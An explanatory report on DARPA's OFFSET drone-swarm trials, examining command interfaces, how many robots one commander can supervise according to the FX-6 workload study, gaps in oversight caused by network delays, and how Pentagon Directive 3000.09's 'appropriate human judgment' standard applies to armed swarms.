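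The method suits searching and surrounding, where the main question is how to spread out the robots. The user can't specify with a drawing that four cameras should face the walls of a building, or that a rover should disarm a particular bomb. Those jobs would still require something like a tactic.

### Speaking to a swarm

SIFT originally wanted the commander to talk to I3 and designed a fixed grammar for this. Each command named the robots or place first, then the action, then the target. Groups and drawn areas had names from the NATO alphabet, such as "alpha" and "bravo".

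Speech recognition worked poorly in the field despite continued effort, and SIFT gave it up. Walker and colleagues blame an aging recognition program, microphones of mixed quality and noisy surroundings. The menus kept the fixed order of the commands, which served as a checklist.

Audio output had problems too. I3 announced when a tactic started or ended, and played a sound when a robot found something. The sound was useful when there was little to find but distracting when there was a lot. The commander also had to talk to the data collector and the safety crew, and often ignored the audio. Better speech recognition would not solve that problem, because a commander can't give spoken commands while talking to colleagues.

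RISE's augmented reality headset used speech, but the software only had to recognize words from a short list. The wearer used a hand to indicate the place. Williamson and colleagues don't report how often the software got a word wrong.

Large language models, which became widely available in late 2022, have revived interest in spoken commands. *Evolution of Language-Guided Control in UAV Systems* (2026) treats them as a substantial advance over the speech and gesture systems of 2017. Language models mainly help by working out what a freely worded request means, which was not the problem I3 had, and they still need a reasonably accurate version of the words.

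Free wording does not always require a large language model. Primordial Labs sells Anura, software for controlling drones by voice. In Army Times' *Voice-controlled drones a military game-changer, Primordial Labs says*, company representative Ritholtz argues that systems based on memorized keywords are "doomed to fail". I3's grammar was such a system, but Walker and colleagues blame its failure on poor recognition and found the fixed structure useful.

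In a demonstration in Virginia, an operator with a headset used Anura, a natural-language control system, to tell drones to climb to certain heights, fly to targets and observe them. These commands resemble OFFSET's primitives more than its tactics. According to heise online's *Primeordial Labs controls military drones with natural language*, Anura runs entirely on local hardware without a large language model, and the US Army ordered 8,000 licenses for 2025 to test it.

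The company Scout AI has gone further toward commanding a group. Tampa Free Press' *One Voice, Many Machines* describes its demonstration in California, where one person directed a mixed fleet of air and ground robots in plain English. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control* reports that the system ran on real hardware without scripted control or manual intervention. But a company's own demonstration provides little evidence of how often commands fail, or how the system would cope with the noise and breakdowns of a three-hour OFFSET session.

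The US military is now running a contest for this kind of interface. NextGen Defense reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, is offering $100 million in prizes for "Orchestrator", software that would let a person command air, ground and sea drones by voice or text. Competitors must complete increasingly complex tasks over several phases.

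In February 2026, OpenAI was working with two of the companies the Pentagon had selected to compete, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. In CCAST, it would have replaced the menus and the abandoned speech input, but other software would still have had to do the dispatcher's work.

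## Could one person supervise more than 100 robots?

Adams and colleagues ask in their title whether one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, and they open the paper with "Yes!" They base this answer on FX-6, where they measured the workload of CCAST's commanders. The answer's significance depends partly on which robots they counted.

### Counting the robots

The published figures for FX-6 refer to different stages of deployment. A robot is staged when team members place it in the launch area, connected when it is on and in contact with the control software, tasked when it has a command, and active only when it carries the command out. Robots drop out at every stage. For example, a connected aircraft may have no task, and a tasked one may fail to take off. Virtual robots avoid most of these problems because they carry out their tasks automatically and cannot block one another.

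| Figure | Robots | What it counts | People giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAST, peak | 226, physical and virtual | Connected to I3 | One |
| CCAST, Raytheon's announcement | 130 physical, 30 virtual | "Controlled" | One |
| RISE, peak | 174 physical | "Controlled" | One |
| CCAST, visitors' day | 91 physical, 30 virtual | Available; 103 deployed | One |
| CCAST, final joint shift | 140 physical, 50 virtual | Available; 110 deployed | Two |

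Walker and colleagues report a peak of 226 robots for CCAST, but the team had only about 200 physical robots, so the count almost certainly includes virtual ones. Taranta and colleagues report a peak of 84 aircraft and 90 rovers for RISE. That peak probably comes from a joint shift with CCAST near the end of FX-6, since the RISE team staged 181 robots for it.

The last two rows come from the workload study. On the day DARPA's invited guests watched, one commander had 91 physical robots in the launch area and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 virtual robots, and the number deployed reached 103. The team planned to use 118 physical robots the next day, but network failures kept all except two on the ground for the first hour and a half. The team then restarted with 81.

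In the shifts with workload data, a single commander supervised more than 100 robots only when some of them were virtual. Raytheon's figure of 130 physical robots may come from another shift, since CCAST completed twenty shifts at FX-6 and Adams and colleagues collected data during twelve of them.

### Measuring the commander's workload

Two commanders took turns. Eight of the twelve shifts took place in the mock town. Rain forced the team to hold the other four in a hotel conference room, with virtual robots only.

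The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Software used these data to estimate cognitive, auditory, speech and physical workload, with a separate neural network for each.

The researchers could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they had no measurements of visual workload. They used an average value from a model of an earlier task instead, and did the same for speech when the microphone data were missing. They calculated the overall workload as:

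workload = 100 × (measured kinds + average values for missing kinds) / 70.4

Because 70.4 is the highest overall workload in the earlier model, the result falls on a scale of 0 to 100. A value of 60 or more counts as overload and 25 or less as underload. The software produced a new estimate every five seconds. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each kind of workload, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7.

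Overload appeared in 377 of 12,181 usable workload estimates, or 3.1 percent. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 percent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds per estimate, overload totaled about 31 minutes in almost 17 hours. Four shifts had no overload, and underload never occurred.

### What overloaded the commanders

On visitors' day, the team wanted to launch every robot at once and keep as many as possible moving while the guests watched. During those 35 minutes, 16.2 percent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 4.7 percent for the rest of the shift.

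Launching so many robots together left many of them stuck behind one another. Normally the commander waits while they find their own new routes, but with guests watching, the commander stepped in early and issued new tactics to get the swarm moving. The highest workload estimate of the study, 70.2, came seven minutes into the shift, while the commander was trying to work out which aircraft were still stuck above the launch area and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or run into a hazard. The longest overload that day, 3 minutes 35 seconds, came after most of the guests had left, while the commander was checking which robots still worked and which needed new batteries.

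Stress probably raised some of these estimates. The commander rated their stress at the maximum 15 minutes before the shift. When the shift began, the software estimated a physical workload of 61, although the commander was not doing anything that strenuous. The software infers physical effort partly from heart rate and breathing, which also rise with stress.

The longest overload in the study lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and happened the next day, when few robots were in use. The wind was gusting at 28 miles per hour and the cellular network kept failing. After each network restart, the team also had to restart the dispatcher and every robot. The commander had test-flown two aircraft, and the team was switching to 30 virtual robots, but the system still wasn't working properly. About half an hour later, the same commander was directing more than 100 virtual robots, and the workload mostly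 stayed in the normal range.

The shift with the largest share of overload, 9.5 percent, took place in the hotel with just 26 virtual robots. Adams and colleagues do not explain this result, and they had no speech data for that day. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that workload depends mainly on swarm size.

In interviews after FX-6, the commanders also put more weight on faults and manual work. One reported feeling "red lined" when automatic allocation was unreliable and they had to pick robots by hand for each tactic. In one shift, this commander had to select only the virtual quadcopters from a mixed group, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety spotters. To send a rover to within two feet of a target, a commander had to allow for errors in the positions of both, and for a route planner that sometimes sent the rover around the whole town. Both commanders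 also found it demanding to talk to colleagues while working in virtual reality.

But a larger swarm has more faults. If 5 percent of the robots fail during a shift, a swarm of 100 will have 5 failures and a swarm of 250 will have 12 or 13. The virtual robots did not break down or get in each other's way, so the calm period with more than 100 of them was a best case.

The commanders' trouble keeping track of lost robots also fits the drone-watching experiment by Hunt and colleagues, in which workload ratings tended to rise after a small loss.

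### How strong is the "yes"?

Both commanders had helped develop CCAST since the program began in 2017, and each used I3 for three to eight hours a week. In a release from Oregon State University, Adams calls them "trained swarm commanders", which is true but understates their experience. The study does not show how well a soldier with a few weeks of training would do.

The measurements have several weaknesses:

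- **Vision:** A fixed average cannot show moments when the commander had too much to look at. One commander considered vision the largest part of the workload, at 35 percent.
- **Noise:** The meter failed during every shift. Even in the five shifts with usable readings, these made up only about 22 percent of the data. The researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average, which affected the cognitive estimates as well as the auditory ones.
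- **Training data:** The neural networks came from an experiment in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that the estimates rose and fell with the commander's tasks. That makes them useful for comparing different moments in a shift. The overall figure of 3.1 percent is less certain because it depends on a fixed threshold from earlier work.

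The estimates also differed from what the commanders felt. The commander who felt "red lined" had 114 of the 377 overload estimates. The other had 263 but did not recall being so overloaded that performance suffered. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged 47.

The commander also had a lot of help. Besides the safety spotters and the people changing batteries, others set up the robots and ran the dispatcher. The experimenter passed on radio messages that needed the commander's attention. The commander gave all the commands but did not make all the decisions, because another team member chose mission plans and tactics, for example by asking for a survey of a particular building.

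The two main accounts of CCAST also describe its success differently. Adams and colleagues write that the commander could "successfully complete the missions". Walker and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the workload study, write that the operator could generally achieve "at least some of the scenario objectives". They report that the swarm surveyed every building in play but had more trouble in the later stages. In the final joint shift, for example, a commander sent five aircraft to neutralize a target that required several robots at once, but only one took off.

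The evidence better supports the more modest claim that an expert with a support team could direct about 100 robots, some of them virtual, and carry out a substantial part of a mission.

### Adding a second commander

For that final shift, DARPA wanted to deploy its largest swarm ever. CCAST and RISE each took half of the town, and CCAST's two commanders divided their half into east and west. They worked in the same room, each using a separate copy of I3, and called out to each other before sending robots near the boundary.

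The software could not reserve robots for either commander. According to Walker and colleagues, one commander could therefore be counting on idle robots that the other then put to work. Each commander could see which tactics the other had started, but not the goal behind them. Walker and colleagues suggest dividing the work differently in future, for instance by giving one commander the aircraft and the other the rovers.

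Adams and colleagues measured only one commander's workload, which never reached overload. This commander felt that sharing the job made it easier. The other, who was responsible for the mission plan, felt it made the job harder, partly because it was sometimes unclear whose command had caused an event near the boundary. Network failures also interrupted the shift repeatedly, so it is weak evidence about whether two commanders are better than one.

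### Gaps in oversight

Even with a manageable workload, a commander could lose track of what the swarm was doing. In one session, network delays left the robot positions shown in I3 at least 30 seconds out of date. The team kept sending out robots anyway. "We were flying blind," one commander said. In 30 seconds, an aircraft moving at 5 meters per second would cover 150 meters, about half the width of the town.

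In the windy shift, I3 received no position data for several minutes after a launch. Some of the older aircraft began falling out of the sky almost immediately, probably because the wind tilted them too far. Colleagues asked the commander to call them back, but the commander could not do so until the data returned, and gave the order about six minutes after the launch.

Even when the network worked, the commander had to remember which robots reported the wrong position and guess whether a stopped robot had crashed or just lost contact. Live video was little help. Adams and colleagues report that the images were poor and bandwidth was limited outdoors, while robots inside buildings had no connection.

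Mission plans were also hard to change. The commander could stop a tactic or request a new one, but I3 offered no real way to revise the plan when the swarm found something unexpected. One commander said starting a plan took little work but caused a lot of anxiety, because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences.

The printed tags also removed the problem of telling civilians from enemies. Adams and colleagues note that real image recognition would make more mistakes, and that showing how certain each identification is could add to the commander's workload.

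In one session, RISE's robots found more than 600 objects in 20 minutes. If a tenth of these were people and the operator needed 10 seconds to check each person, the checks would take about ten minutes, or half of that time. FX-6 did not test whether a commander could make such checks while directing the swarm.

### Human judgment and Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, excludes unarmed robots but would cover an armed version of OFFSET's swarm. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an earlier US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term.

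The wording may have changed since, because a presidential memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the phrase into law and also require "ultimate human responsibility". Senator Mark Kelly introduced a separate bill on human judgment, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

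Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. It is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if a person supervises and can intervene. CCAST robots behaved in both ways. The commander sometimes selected a particular hazard and sent robots to neutralize it. But rovers on patrol disarmed whatever hazards they found along a route the commander had chosen. With real weapons, the patrol would probably count as autonomous.

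Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 directive's phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. This is a practical problem for a swarm because the phrase leaves unclear how many machines one person may supervise and how much time each decision needs.

An article in War on the Rocks defends the emphasis on judgment, arguing that talk of a human "loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. On this view, it matters most that a person takes responsibility for authorizing force before the weapon is deployed. A swarm commander could do this by approving a mission plan, so the number of robots would be less important.

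But the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the same standard to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. By that measure, the delays and missing data at FX-6 would be serious failures, even if the commander's workload was low.

The two views differ most when the situation changes after launch. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a formation of enemy tanks. When the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers searching for each one.

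OFFSET's missions had a similar problem. Their later stages depended on what the swarm found in the earlier ones, so a commander could not have judged every target in advance. Approving each target separately would let a person decide using current information, but it would also add more of the detailed, one-by-one work that the commanders at FX-6 found hardest.
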